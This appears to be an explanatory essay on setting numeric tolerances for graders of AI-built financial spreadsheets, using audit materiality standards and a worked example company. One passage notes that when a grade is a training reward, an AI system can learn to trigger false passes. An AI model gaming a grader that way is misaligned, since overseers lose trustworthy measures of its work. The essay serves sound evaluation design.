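# Audit materiality as a basis for numeric tolerances when grading AI-built spreadsheets

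## What a cell check decides and what auditors mean by material

AI systems now build and repair financial workbooks, such as budgets, company valuations and forecasts of whether a borrower can keep up its payments. To measure how well a system does this, researchers give it a task and run a program that compares the finished workbook with an expert's version, cell by cell. Whoever designs the program has to choose how large a difference between two numbers to accept.

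Auditors make a comparable choice when they judge whether the errors in a company's published financial statements are large enough to matter. Such statements usually contain small errors, and auditors call an error material if it could change a decision that someone makes based on the statements. They set a monetary limit for the statements as a whole and lower limits for items where smaller errors could affect readers' decisions. A designer who borrowed this method would give each cell its own limit, based on what the workbook is for.

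### How a program grades a cell

The program grades each of the AI's numbers against a *reference value*, the number in the same cell of the expert's workbook. Some cells matter more to the task than others. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) tests AI systems on 321 business spreadsheet tasks. Its program first identifies the target cells, the ones the AI had to change, by finding where the workbook the AI received differs from the expert's finished version. An average task has about 594 target cells.

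Before checking the answer cells, the testing program in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) rejects files that will not open, recalculates the workbook so that formulas yield numbers, and converts digits stored as text to numbers and dates to Excel's serial numbers.

What remains is a comparison of two numbers. Write x for the AI's number and r for the reference value. The *tolerance* is the largest difference from r that still passes, and a designer can state it in three basic ways:

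- Exact match: x = r. The tolerance is zero.
- Absolute tolerance: |x − r| ≤ a, where a is a fixed amount. With r = 200 and a = 2, anything from 198 to 202 passes.
- Relative tolerance: |x − r| ≤ p·|r|, where p is a percentage. With r = 200 and p = 5%, anything from 190 to 210 passes.

The relative rule allows no error when the reference value is 0. Many financial workbooks contain a check cell that subtracts liabilities and equity from assets, and in a correct workbook the result is 0. Any percentage of 0 is 0, so only an exact 0 passes. A workbook whose check cell holds 0.0000001 fails, even if the difference arises only because computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. Reference values close to zero have a similar problem, since a 5% tolerance on 0.01 allows an error of only 0.0005. *PEP 485*, the proposal that gave Python its test for approximate equality, explains that "no value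 is small relative to zero" (Barker, 2015).

His remedy was to apply both tolerances and let the larger one govern. For a grader the combined rule is

|x − r| ≤ max(a, p·|r|).

The fixed amount sets the limit when |r| is below a/p, and the percentage sets it above that point. With a = 0.1 and p = 1%, the switch comes at 10, so a reference value of 400 gets a tolerance of 4, while reference values of 4 and 0 both get 0.1. Python's function takes the percentage of whichever number is larger, x or r, because it treats the two alike. A grader knows which number is the reference, and Barker considered it appropriate in that case to scale to the known value. At 5% and r = 100, the highest accepted value is 105 when the tolerance is scaled to the reference and about 105.3 with Python's method, a difference that will rarely matter. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, adds the two tolerances,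 which roughly doubles the permitted difference near the switching point.

None of this settles what a and p should be. Barker left Python's absolute tolerance at zero by default because he found no value that suited the general case and feared that any other default would let bad results through unnoticed. Designers who pick numbers often reason from the spread of correct answers. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of AI agents on biological data, allows a difference of 50 on a count of 1,374,915 biological cells (under 0.004%), on the grounds that reasonable analysts who filter the data in a slightly different order will get counts that far apart. This is a sound argument for a minimum tolerance, but it doesn't establish how much wider the tolerance could be before someone who relied on the number was harmed.

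### Two ways to grade wrongly

A *false failure* is a cell or workbook that the grader marks wrong although a competent user would accept it. A *false pass* is one that the grader marks right although it contains an error that matters to the *model user*, the person who uses the workbook to make a decision, such as a lender, a buyer or a manager. Widening a tolerance can only turn failures into passes, so it removes false failures at the risk of adding false passes, and narrowing it does the reverse.

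When a grader requires every cell to match, a small error rate per cell becomes a large one per workbook. If the grader wrongly fails one correct cell in a thousand, and these mistakes are independent, a correct workbook with 594 target cells would fail about 45% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁹⁴). The true share would probably be lower, since cells depend on one another and real mistakes therefore cluster, but a designer still cannot treat a rare false failure in a single cell as harmless.

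Both mistakes matter more when the grade is also the reward in training, because training pushes the AI system toward whatever the grader accepts. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that false failures slowed learning on mathematics problems. False passes can do more harm. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concluded that false passes a system can learn to trigger may stall its progress or make it collapse.

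Both definitions lean on a judgment about which errors matter to a user. Auditors have a written standard for that judgment.

### Misstatement and materiality

An auditor starts from the *misstatement*. FRC's *Evaluation of Misstatements Identified During the Audit* (2016), a standard from the UK's audit regulator, defines it as a difference between what a company reports for an item and what the accounting rules require. The difference may be in the item's amount, classification, presentation or disclosure, and may result from error or fraud. The closest equivalent in a graded workbook is x − r, where the expert's number takes the place of what the accounting rules require.

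Materiality separates misstatements that matter from those that don't. HKICPA's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2009) is the Hong Kong accounting institute's version of the international standard, ISA 320. Under it, misstatements are material if, individually or together, they "could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of users." American auditors of listed companies follow *AS 2105*, a standard of the US audit oversight board (PCAOB), which adopts the test from a 1976 Supreme Court ruling. Under that test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. "Substantial likelihood" seems the more demanding phrase, but both tests depend on how the misstatement could affect the decisions of someone reading the numbers. The preparer's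 carelessness is irrelevant, and the size of the error alone does not determine whether it is material.

The user in these definitions is idealized. HKICPA has auditors consider the common needs of users as a group and set aside needs specific to individuals. Auditors may assume that users know something about business and accounting, study the statements with reasonable diligence, accept that estimates are uncertain, and understand that companies and auditors work to levels of materiality. The "competent user" in the definition of a false failure is similar, so a lender who rejected a valuation over a one-dollar difference would not count as one.

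Whether a misstatement is material depends only partly on its size. PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the companion standard on evaluating audit results, lists circumstances in which a small misstatement may be material, such as when it turns a loss into a profit, affects whether a company complies with the terms of a loan, or grows larger when someone uses the figure to calculate a purchase price. Auditors also set lower limits for particular accounts or disclosures where smaller errors would sway a reader.

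Auditing offers a reason to let tolerances differ, because the harm an error does depends on how someone uses the number. A small error in one place can matter more than a large one in another. The question is whether this reasoning can justify setting a spreadsheet cell's tolerance by the size of its value and its role in the workbook, and whether such tolerances would fail correct work less often without passing errors that matter.

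### A small company to test it on

The example is a workbook that forecasts one year of results for an invented company. Amounts are in millions of dollars unless the table gives another unit.

| Item | Reference value | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 400 | Sales for the year |
| Four cost lines | 200, 100, 16 and 4 | Running costs, 320 in all |
| EBITDA | 80 | Earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization: revenue less the four costs |
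| Depreciation | 20 | The year's share of what the company's long-lived equipment cost |
| Interest | 20 | The yearly charge on its debt |
| Pre-tax income | 40 | EBITDA less depreciation and interest |
| Tax | 10 | 25% of pre-tax income |
| Net income | 30 | Profit left for the owners |
| Total assets | 600 | Everything the company owns or has a claim to |
| Net debt | 276 | Borrowings less cash |
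| Net debt/EBITDA | 3.45 (ratio) | Debt as a multiple of yearly earnings; the loan agreement sets a limit of 3.50 |
| Next-year free cash flow | 30 | Cash the business should produce next year after tax and investment |
| Discount rate | 9% | The yearly return that a buyer requires |
| Growth rate | 2% | How fast cash flow should grow from then on |
| Terminal value | 428.6 | What all the cash flows from next year onward are worth |

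The terminal value is next year's cash flow divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate, or 30/(0.09 − 0.02) = 428.6. This is a standard formula for a cash flow that grows at a constant rate forever. Free cash flow and net income both happen to be 30, but they are separate figures.

A lender reading this workbook looks at the debt ratio, which is 0.05 below its limit. A buyer looks at the terminal value, and a manager might look at pre-tax income. Each of these is a *key output*, a result that a model user bases a decision on.

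With a uniform relative tolerance of 5%, the workbook's revenue passes anywhere from 380 to 420. An error of 20 is half of pre-tax income, so if costs are correct, revenue of 420 raises pre-tax income from 40 to 60. A grader that also checks the pre-tax cell would catch this, since 60 is outside the range of 38 to 42, but only if that cell's formula uses the wrong revenue figure. The check can also miss offsetting errors. If revenue is 416 and every cost line is 5% too high, EBITDA is still exactly 80 and every cell passes. The same tolerance also passes a debt ratio of 3.60, which wrongly shows the company in breach of its loan.

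A flat tolerance of 2 works better for revenue, where it equals 0.5%, and for pre-tax income, where it equals 5%. But it is too loose for small cells. The smallest cost line has a reference value of 4, so any answer from 2 to 6 passes, an error of up to 50%. The tolerance is also meaningless for cells in other units. The discount rate, stored as 0.09, could be 2.00 (200%) and still pass, and a debt ratio of 5.4 could pass too.

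A designer might go back to percentages and set the tolerance at 0.5%, so that revenue can differ by no more than $2 million. That allows the smallest cost line to differ by only $20,000. If the expert rounded that line to $4.0 million and the AI's workbook carries it unrounded as $4.04 million, the cell fails over a $40,000 difference, which is 0.1% of pre-tax income.

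## How spreadsheet graders compare numbers now, and why correct work fails

Most current benchmarks for AI-built spreadsheets don't set a percentage tolerance like this. Some accept only an exact match, while others use a language model to grade against a list of criteria. Correct work can fail under both methods, and a wider tolerance would prevent only some of those failures.

### Exact match

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *SpreadsheetBench* from 912 questions that people had asked on Excel forums. Using a grading method from programming contests, they test each solution on about three spreadsheets to see whether it still works when the data change. The comparison is strict. GPT for Work, which sells an AI add-in for Excel, reports in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* that a trailing space or a rounded percentage is enough to fail a task in SpreadsheetBench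 Verified, a cleaned-up set of 400 of these tasks.

In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Ma and colleagues require the AI to match every target cell exactly and leave all other cells unchanged. A workbook with 593 of its 594 target cells right therefore scores the same as one with none right. The best system completed 34.89% of the tasks, and only 12% of those that involved repairing a faulty workbook. The strict rule may partly explain these results. But the paper found that the main problems were that AI systems inspected the workbook too little and edited the wrong cells, and those attempts would have failed under any numeric tolerance.

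Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) grades each task in two modes. In template mode, the AI fills in a prepared workbook, and its cells must match the expert's exactly. In scratch mode, it builds the workbook from nothing and earns partial credit on a rubric, a list of criteria covering numbers, formulas and presentation. The numerical criteria are met when values match the expert's, but Vals AI's description gives no tolerance. When version 1.1 replaced version 1.0 in October 2026, Vals AI announced a new language model to apply the rubric, GPT-6 Luna, but no new rule for comparing numbers.

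A program that rounds both numbers before checking for an exact match can accept a larger difference than one it rejects. With rounding to two decimals, 1.2151 and 1.2249 both become 1.22 and pass, though they are almost 0.01 apart. But 1.2249 and 1.2251 become 1.22 and 1.23 and fail, though they are 0.0002 apart. Different software can also round the same number differently. In *Rounding does not always match Excel's display values*, tom-groves (2018) reported that Excel and a software library displayed the stored value 656.685 as numbers 0.01 apart. A designer who wants a small tolerance should subtract the unrounded numbers and compare the difference with the tolerance.

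### Rubrics and model judges

Stated tolerances are rare. *BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,225 criteria to grade 92 tasks in which an AI builds or changes a financial workbook. One criterion requires a company's implied share price to be within 2% of $380.88, and another requires its total debt to be within 2% of $19,603.7 million. A language model that can open and recalculate the workbook judges whether each criterion is met. In another 39 tasks, the AI answers a question about an existing workbook. The sample answer for these tasks has a tolerance of $0.05 million on a reference value of $113.00 million, or about 0.04%.

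Because each criterion contains its own reference value, this format would let a designer choose a tolerance for each cell. In the examples, however, a share price and a debt balance both get 2%, and Kundurthy and colleagues refer to ±2% as the rubric's tolerance in general. In the invented company's workbook, that tolerance would allow EBITDA of 78.5 when the correct value is 80. With net debt of 276, the debt ratio would then be 3.516, above the loan's limit of 3.50. The ratio cell would also pass, since 2% allows anything up to 3.519.

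*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) gives no numeric tolerance in its description of the rubrics. Finance professionals wrote up to 140 criteria per task, with several levels of credit, and the penalty for a mistake grows with the work needed to correct it. That penalty suits an employer deciding whether to repair a draft or start again, but it can differ sharply from the harm the mistake causes someone who uses the spreadsheet. An analyst can correct a mistyped discount rate in seconds, but Krumdick and colleagues note that an error of one percentage point in that rate can shift a valuation by hundreds of millions of dollars. In the small workbook, a rate of 10% instead of 9% lowers the terminal value from 428.6 to 375.

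Some errors leave the number unchanged. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that had to add up four quarters of results but used a range that was off by one. The quarterly figures were so similar that the final answer still came out as expected, so any numeric tolerance, even an exact match, would have passed it. The paper's model judge, which compares the workbook with an expert's and passes or fails each criterion, caught the mistake.

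A later version of that benchmark, described in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), goes back to checking the numbers with a program. Each of its 101 tasks has questions about the results, and one wrong answer fails the accuracy criterion. One task has 130 questions, so rare false failures would add up across them, much as they do across target cells. A model judge handles 109 of the 129 criteria, mostly ones such as whether labels are clear.

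Model judges can accept a layout or method that the expert did not use, but they also make mistakes. Yen and colleagues tested a judge that was 92% accurate against 408 expert annotations. Krumdick and colleagues found that their judge consistently scored AI-built models higher than human experts did, even with a detailed rubric. A designer can calculate in advance which numbers a tolerance will accept, but can't do this for a judge.

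None of these benchmarks describes a tolerance that depends on what a cell is for. Such tolerances are technically possible, since a grader could store a tolerance and a weight next to each reference value.

### Which failures a wider tolerance would prevent

GPT for Work's product failed 30 of the 400 tasks in SpreadsheetBench Verified. The company judged 19 of the 30 answers "debatable" and 11 plainly wrong, though it had an interest in the result. It also proposed 21 corrections to the benchmark, and the maintainers accepted four. They may be reluctant to concede faults, so four is better read as the minimum number of valid corrections.

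The company's two detailed examples would have failed at any numeric tolerance. In one, the instructions said to delete blank rows but not whether a row counts as blank when only its first column is empty. In the other, one sentence of the instructions asked for both a whole-number percentage and two decimals. The AI wrote 67% where the reference had 66.67%, a difference of 0.5%. The task also asked for the words "WIN RATE" after the percentage, so the cell holds text, and a grader would have to extract the number before applying a tolerance.

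Correct work fails for five main reasons: rounding, different units or signs, a defensible alternative method, a different layout, and an error in the reference workbook. A wider tolerance is a suitable fix only for rounding.

Typing in a rounded figure or using Excel's ROUND function changes the stored value, while formatting a cell to show fewer decimals normally changes only what appears on screen. Microsoft's *Floating-point arithmetic may give inaccurate results in Excel* attributes the differences that come from inexact storage to a limit of 15 significant digits. A very small absolute tolerance usually absorbs these differences.

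The exception is a formula whose result depends on whether another cell is exactly zero. Telerik's *spreadsheet returns incorrect dependent formula results*, a bug report about another spreadsheet program, appears to show such a case. Two cells that were 0 in Excel became about 0.00000000004 in the other program, and a cell that depended on them changed from 55,110.31 to 0. No sensible tolerance covers that difference, so a grader should recalculate the AI's workbook and the reference workbook in the same program, preferably the one the model user will have.

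Differences in units are far too large for a tolerance to cover. EBITDA of 80 in millions is 80,000 in thousands, so a grader expecting 80 would need a tolerance of 99,900% to accept 80,000. The grader should convert the numbers to the same unit before comparing them.

Signs need more care because some analysts enter a cost of 200 as −200 and add it, while others enter 200 and subtract it. A 200% tolerance would accept both but would also accept 0 and 600. Ignoring signs would hide real mistakes, and Kundurthy and colleagues list adding instead of subtracting among the recurring causes of wrong values. A grader can accept a reversed sign on a cost line when the total that depends on it is right. If the workbook stores −200 and adds it, EBITDA is still 80, but if it subtracts −200, EBITDA comes to 480. Poeltl and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every AI system house standards that fix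 the sign convention and number formats.

A correct number can fail because it is in a cell that the grader doesn't check. The AI model Grok 4.5 scored 38% in Vals AI's template mode and 67% in scratch mode. Vals AI attributes such gaps, which are widest among weaker models, to having to match the expert's structure cell for cell in template mode. The strongest models did better in template mode than in scratch mode, so exact matching isn't always the harder test.

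A wide tolerance can hide a layout error that matters. Suppose revenue grows 3% a year and the AI puts every year's figure one column too early. Each cell is then 3% too high, so the whole row passes with a 5% tolerance. Kundurthy and colleagues list misaligned dates among the recurring mistakes they found.

When the reference value is wrong, the remedy is to correct it. Shortcut (2025), a company that makes a spreadsheet AI, presented SpreadsheetBench Verified as a cleaner version of the original benchmark, but the four corrections that the maintainers accepted from GPT for Work came after that cleaning. BLUEFIN's paper appears to contain another error. In an example of a test where the judge changes an input, Kundurthy and colleagues raise the discount rate from 8.5% to 10% and expect the company's value to rise from $3,820 million to about $4,205 million. A higher discount rate normally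 lowers a valuation. If a real rubric contained that criterion, correct workbooks would fail it at any reasonable tolerance.

### How large a difference rounding can cause

The *noise floor* of a cell is the largest difference from the reference value that rounding alone can produce in correct work. Suppose the expert rounded 20 cost lines to the nearest 0.1 before adding them, and the AI's workbook adds the same lines unrounded. Each line can differ by at most 0.05. If all 20 differ by that much in the same direction, the totals are 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 apart.

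Usually the differences partly cancel. If a rounding error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05, its average square is 0.1²/12. Its standard deviation, a common measure of typical size, is the square root of that, 0.1/√12 = 0.029. When errors are independent, their average squares add up, so the standard deviation of a total of 20 lines is √20 times as large:

0.1/√12 × √20 ≈ 0.13.

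For n lines rounded to the nearest u, the worst case is n·u/2 and the typical difference is u·√(n/12).

The typical figure of 0.13 is too tight to use as a tolerance, because about a third of correct totals would differ by more than that. Tripling it to 0.39 would fail only about 0.3% of correct totals, but most correct workbooks would still fail if each had 594 such totals and all of them had to pass. The errors may also not be independent. If a forecast repeats a monthly cost of 4.04 twenty times and the expert rounded it to 4.0, every error has the same size and direction, and the totals differ by 0.8. When all cells have to pass, the worst case is the safer choice, as long as the tolerance is still small enough to catch harmful errors.

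The table applies this to the small company, in a case where one workbook uses dollar inputs rounded to $0.1 million and rates rounded to 0.1 percentage points, and the other uses the unrounded inputs.

| Cell | Reference value | Typical difference | Largest difference | Largest difference as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 400 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01% |
| Smallest cost line | 4 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1.3% |
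| EBITDA | 80 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.3% |
| Pre-tax income | 40 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.9% |
| Net debt/EBITDA | 3.45 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.3% |
| Terminal value | 428.6 | 2.5 | 6.9 | 1.6% |

No single percentage tolerance suits even these harmless differences. A tolerance of 0.5% is 40 times what is needed for revenue and less than a third of what is needed for the terminal value. The terminal value is sensitive to rounding because its formula divides by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. That gap is only 7 percentage points, and rounding both rates can change it by 0.1 points.

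These figures apply only when the two workbooks start from differently rounded inputs. If the task supplies the inputs and neither workbook rounds intermediate results, the noise floor is close to zero.

### Why a tolerance cannot judge a method

A change of method can produce a much larger difference than rounding. Discounting converts a future cash flow into its value today, at a rate of 9% a year in the example. An analyst can treat each year's cash as arriving at the end of the year or, on average, in the middle. Mid-year discounting treats every cash flow as arriving half a year earlier, which multiplies its value today by √1.09, or 1.044. The terminal value rises by 4.4%, from 428.6 to 447.4.

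With a 5% tolerance, 447.4 passes. That is the right result if the instructions left the timing open, but if they specified year-end cash flows, the grader has passed a valuation that is $18.9 million too high. Regardless of what the instructions said about timing, whether mid-year discounting passes depends on the discount rate. It fails at any rate above 10.25% with a 5% tolerance, and at any rate above about 4% with a 2% tolerance.

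Real mistakes can be just as small. Poeltl and colleagues describe a task that asks for a company's value on 20 July 2027, where careless use of an Excel function gives the value as of 201 days earlier. At a 9% discount rate, that answer would be about 4.6% too low. This is almost the same size as the effect of mid-year discounting, and it would also pass at a 5% tolerance. In another of their examples, an AI divides a yearly cost by twelve when the cost is actually $100 a day. January comes out at $3,041.67 instead of $3,100, a 1.9% error that would pass even at a 2% tolerance.

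If the task permits more than one method, a grader can store a reference value for each and keep the tolerance narrow. With a tolerance of 0.5% around 428.6 and 447.4, it would accept answers from 426.4 to 430.7 and from 445.2 to 449.7. It would reject 437, which matches neither method, and 408.7, the result of the 201-day mistake. The grader should also check that the workbook uses the same method throughout. If only one method is acceptable, the instructions need to name it.

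### When the limits cross

A tolerance must be wide enough to accept rounding differences but narrow enough to reject errors that would harm the model's user. In the table, rounding can move EBITDA by up to 0.25, which sets the lower limit. For the lender, the upper limit comes from the loan agreement. With net debt of 276, the debt ratio reaches 3.50 when EBITDA falls to 276/3.5 = 78.86, so an understatement of more than 1.14 would make the company appear to be in breach. A 0.5% tolerance (0.4) lies between these limits, but a 2% tolerance (1.6) is too wide.

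Sometimes no tolerance accepts the correct answer while rejecting errors that matter. Suppose the correct debt ratio is 3.45, but the expert rounded it to one decimal, so the reference cell holds 3.5. Any tolerance wide enough to accept 3.45 also accepts 3.55, which is over the loan's limit, and any narrower tolerance rejects the correct ratio.

The designer should first try to reduce the noise. Recalculating the reference from the expert's unrounded figures restores 3.45 and lowers the noise floor to 0.011 or less, well below the 0.05 gap between the ratio and its limit. If the model user needs a rounded ratio, the instructions can include a rounding rule and the grader can check the unrounded figures behind the ratio.

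Some noise will remain if the source documents contain only rounded figures. The grader then needs evidence besides the distance between two numbers. It can inspect the formula, or change an input substantially and check that the result moves as it should, as in BLUEFIN. It could also check only whether the ratio is above or below the limit, but this doesn't help when rounding alone could put a correct answer on either side. In that case, an expert has to review the cell, or the designer should leave it out of the score.

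## How auditors set materiality, step by step

The upper limit of a tolerance depends on who uses the model, and auditors have a procedure for calculating such a limit. They choose a base, apply a percentage to it and set a lower working threshold. They then set separate limits for sensitive items, fix an amount below which they ignore errors, and revise these figures as they learn more about the company.

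The rules for setting materiality are in ISA 320 and PCAOB's AS 2105. The current British version of ISA 320 is FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025). These standards specify which amounts auditors set, but they don't fix any percentages. AS 2105 contains none, and the British standard includes two as examples. The customary percentages come from audit firms' internal manuals and professional guidance.

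### Choosing a base

The *materiality base* is the figure, such as pre-tax income, to which an auditor applies a percentage. (Auditing standards call it a benchmark, a word that in AI means a test.) It ties the threshold to something that readers of the financial statements care about. The FRC tells auditors to consider which items users focus on, the company's industry and stage of life, how its owners finance it, and how much the figure varies from year to year. If a company is financed entirely by debt, for example, users may care more about its assets than its earnings. For companies that aim to make a profit, auditors often choose pre-tax income from continuing operations.

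CEAOB (2022), the committee of Europe's audit regulators, studied 495 audits by the four largest firms (the Big Four). In their manuals, the firms prefer to base materiality on a measure of earnings for companies with listed shares, on the grounds that shareholders mainly decide whether to buy, hold or sell, and earnings strongly influence the share price. Auditors often departed from this preference. Among 188 commercial and industrial companies, 42% of auditors used some version of pre-tax profit and 35% used revenue. For banks, the most common base was equity, the owners' stake in the business. Auditors justified these departures by citing volatile profits, losses or the long-term nature of the business.

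The choice of base can change the threshold by a factor of more than 20. In an example from CEAOB, an insurer has assets of €300 billion, equity of €18 billion, revenue of €20 billion and pre-tax profit of €2 billion. At typical percentages, the threshold is €100 million based on profit, €200 million based on revenue, €315 million based on equity and €2,250 million based on assets, which is more than the insurer's entire pre-tax profit.

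### Applying a percentage

Multiplying the base by a percentage gives *overall materiality*, the auditor's threshold for the financial statements as a whole. The PCAOB requires "a specified amount" because auditors need a number to plan how much to test. The FRC describes the percentage as "a starting point". Its examples are 5% of pre-tax income for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit organization, but it says higher or lower percentages may be appropriate. The percentage is normally higher for profit than for revenue because profit is usually much smaller.

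ISA 320 recommends no method for calculating materiality, according to the audit manual of ICPAK, Kenya's accounting institute. McWall's guidance, *Materiality and its Practicalities*, lists common percentages for several bases. The table applies her ranges and ISA 320's own example, 5% of pre-tax income, to the small company from the earlier sections. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Base | Value | Customary percentage | Overall materiality |
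|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax income | 40 | 5% | 2.0 |
| Revenue | 400 | 0.5–1% | 2.0–4.0 |
| Total assets | 600 | 1–2% | 6.0–12.0 |
| Profit after tax | 30 | 5–10% | 1.5–3.0 |

The thresholds range from 1.5 to 12.0, a factor of eight, for the same company and the same readers. If pre-tax income is 3 too high, the error exceeds the threshold in the first row but is well below the one in the third.

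This difference can change the auditor's opinion. CEAOB gives the example of a €25 million error that management refuses to correct. The auditor issues a clean opinion if overall materiality is €30 million, but a qualified opinion if it is €20 million. A qualified opinion here means that the statements are fair except for that error.

Total assets account for much of the spread, and McWall's range for them is fairly high. According to CEAOB, three of the Big Four firms use no more than 1% of total assets. A range of 0.5–1% would give a threshold of 3.0 to 6.0 and reduce the spread across all four bases to a factor of four.

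Within a range, auditors choose a lower percentage when they think errors are more likely. Under the Big Four's manuals, they also consider whether the company has loan agreements with financial limits, whether its industry is heavily regulated, and how widely its statements circulate.

Some auditors average several bases instead of choosing one, which McWall thinks might suit a first-year audit. For the small company, the midpoints of the four ranges are 2.0, 3.0, 9.0 and 2.25, which average about 4.1, twice the threshold from pre-tax income alone. Leaving out total assets lowers the average to 2.4, so the result still depends on which bases the auditor includes. CEAOB found no such averaging in its 495 audits.

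### When profit is a poor base

Five percent of pre-tax income works badly as a threshold when that income is unusually small. Suppose the small company closes a factory at a one-off cost of 36, so pre-tax income falls from 40 to 4. Overall materiality drops to 0.2, although the business is otherwise the same size. In the earlier example, rounding alone could move pre-tax income by 0.35, so some correct work would fail at this threshold.

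Auditors deal with one-off items by using a normalized profit, an estimate of what the company earns in an ordinary year. Adding back the closure cost restores the base to 40 and the threshold to 2.0. Deciding what counts as one-off is difficult. In its *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017), the FRC objected to adding back property losses when a company records similar losses year after year, since they are a normal part of its business. Even so, auditors of the 350 largest companies on the London market used an adjusted or normalized profit more often than the profit in the financial statements.

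When profits swing widely, auditors can switch to gross profit or revenue, or average profits over several years. Profits of 60, 40 and −10 average 30, which gives a threshold of 1.5 at 5%. The FRC review found averages especially common for mining and oil companies, whose profits follow commodity prices. Three firms also let auditors use forecasts, and the FRC wanted those auditors to explain why future profits were relevant to errors in the current year.

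Thin margins are harder to deal with because a company that earns 2 on revenue of 400 every year has no better year to use as a guide. Five percent of its profit is 0.1, which may be too strict, while 0.5% of its revenue is 2.0, which would allow an error as large as the entire profit. If profit is small only because an owner-manager takes most of it as pay, the FRC suggests using profit before tax and the owner's pay.

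For companies that are close to breaking even or owe more than they own, ICPAK advises against using formulas. It says auditors should instead consider how the business is funded and what level of profit or debt would make its funders withdraw. The lender's limit of 1.14 for understatements of EBITDA came from the same approach, since it started from the terms of the loan.

If a loss-making company has plenty of net assets, ICPAK generally advises auditors to ignore the size of the loss. The FRC reviewed eight big firms' manuals in 2017 and found that they typically had little or no guidance on loss-making companies.

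### Leaving room for errors that add up

Suppose overall materiality for the small company is 2.0, and two errors each overstate pre-tax income by 1.2. Neither is material alone, but together they overstate it by 2.4. An auditor who looked only for errors above 2.0 could miss both.

Several small errors can add up to a material one, so auditors also set *performance materiality*, a threshold lower than overall materiality. The FRC says its purpose is to reduce "aggregation risk", the probability that uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed overall materiality. The PCAOB uses the term *tolerable misstatement* for the amount an auditor sets for an account or disclosure. This amount must be below overall materiality, and auditors must take into account the errors they found in earlier years when setting it.

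Most firms set performance materiality at 50% to 75% of overall materiality, or 1.0 to 1.5 for the small company. McWall reports that many auditors use 60% to 75%. Of the Big Four firms in the CEAOB survey, one lets staff choose 50% or 75%, another allows 50%, 65% or 75%, and a third allows 50%, 75% or 90%. The fourth has no fixed scale.

The percentage is supposed to depend on the company, and to be lower if the company has a history of errors, weak internal controls or high turnover among accounting staff. FRC says that setting it is not "a simple mechanical calculation", but in practice it sometimes looks like one. In CEAOB's sample, the four firms' averages for repeat audits ranged from 63% to 77%. At two of the firms, engagement risk made almost no difference to the percentage, and CEAOB wondered whether a 25% reduction had become standard. In first-year audits, when the auditor knows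 the company least, one firm lowered its average to 51%, while two others barely changed theirs.

Performance materiality mainly determines how much an auditor tests. In a simple formula from CEAOB, when the auditor expects no errors, the number of items to test is

population × confidence factor / tolerable misstatement.

Auditors use a higher confidence factor when they want more assurance. With a factor of 2, testing the small company's revenue of 400 takes 800 items if tolerable misstatement is 1.0 and about 533 if it is 1.5, so a looser threshold means less work. CEAOB notes that software able to test every transaction can remove sampling risk, which may considerably change the role of performance materiality.

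### Setting lower limits for sensitive items

*Specific materiality* is a threshold for a particular account or disclosure, set below the one for the financial statements as a whole. Under the PCAOB's AS 2105, auditors must set one if there is a substantial likelihood that errors smaller than the overall threshold "would influence the judgment of a reasonable investor." ISA 320 has a similar rule, and its examples include directors' pay, dealings with people or companies connected to the business, and research costs at a drug company. CEAOB adds earnings per share and compliance with the terms of a bank loan.

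The small company's overall materiality of 2.0 is looser than the lender's limit of 1.14 for understatements of EBITDA, so an auditor could set 1.14 as a specific limit. Auditors also set performance materiality below each specific limit. At 75% of the 1.14 limit, it would be about 0.86.

Neither standard gives a usual percentage for specific materiality. Auditors set it in only 12% of the audits that CEAOB examined. CEAOB also surveyed 247 chairs of audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's audit, and only 13% had discussed specific materiality with their auditor. Some companies may have had no item that needed it, but CEAOB still urged auditors to consider more carefully whether to set it.

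### Ignoring what is clearly trivial

Auditors keep a running list of the errors they find so that they can judge the total. They need not record errors below the *clearly trivial threshold*. When they are unsure whether an error is clearly trivial, they must record it.

The usual threshold for trivial errors is 5% of overall materiality, or 0.1 for the small company. Auditors used 5% in 84% of the audits in CEAOB's sample and 10% in another 12%, rarely with a proper justification. All eight firms in the FRC review had a range of 0% to 5%. At 5%, 20 errors at the threshold, all in the same direction, add up to overall materiality.

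An error of 0.5 in the small company's pre-tax income is well below overall materiality but above the trivial threshold. The auditor records it and asks management to correct it. If management refuses, the auditor adds it to the total of uncorrected errors and reports it to the audit committee. Auditors therefore have an intermediate category that a pass/fail grader lacks.

### Revising the amounts

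Auditors usually set these amounts before the year's results are final, so they may have to revise them later. The FRC requires auditors to revise an amount whenever they learn something that would have led them to set a different one at the start, such as a decision to sell a large part of the business. The PCAOB also gives the example of a major new contract that draws attention to one part of the company.

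If the small company's pre-tax income turns out to be 24 instead of 40, overall materiality falls from 2.0 to 1.2. Performance materiality falls to between 0.6 and 0.9, and the trivial threshold to 0.06. An auditor who planned tests using a performance materiality of 1.5 must then consider whether those tests were thorough enough. Auditors revisited their thresholds in 29% of the audits in CEAOB's sample.

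ISA 320 also requires auditors to record each materiality amount, the factors behind it and any later change. A reviewer can then see why the auditor chose each amount, even if the reviewer would have chosen a different one.

### How far auditors differ in practice

The Big Four use different ranges for the same base. The next table, in millions of dollars, applies the ranges that CEAOB reports for listed companies, banks and insurers to the small company.

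| Base | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax income (40) | 2.0–3.2 | up to 2.0 | 2.0–4.0 | 1.2–2.0 |
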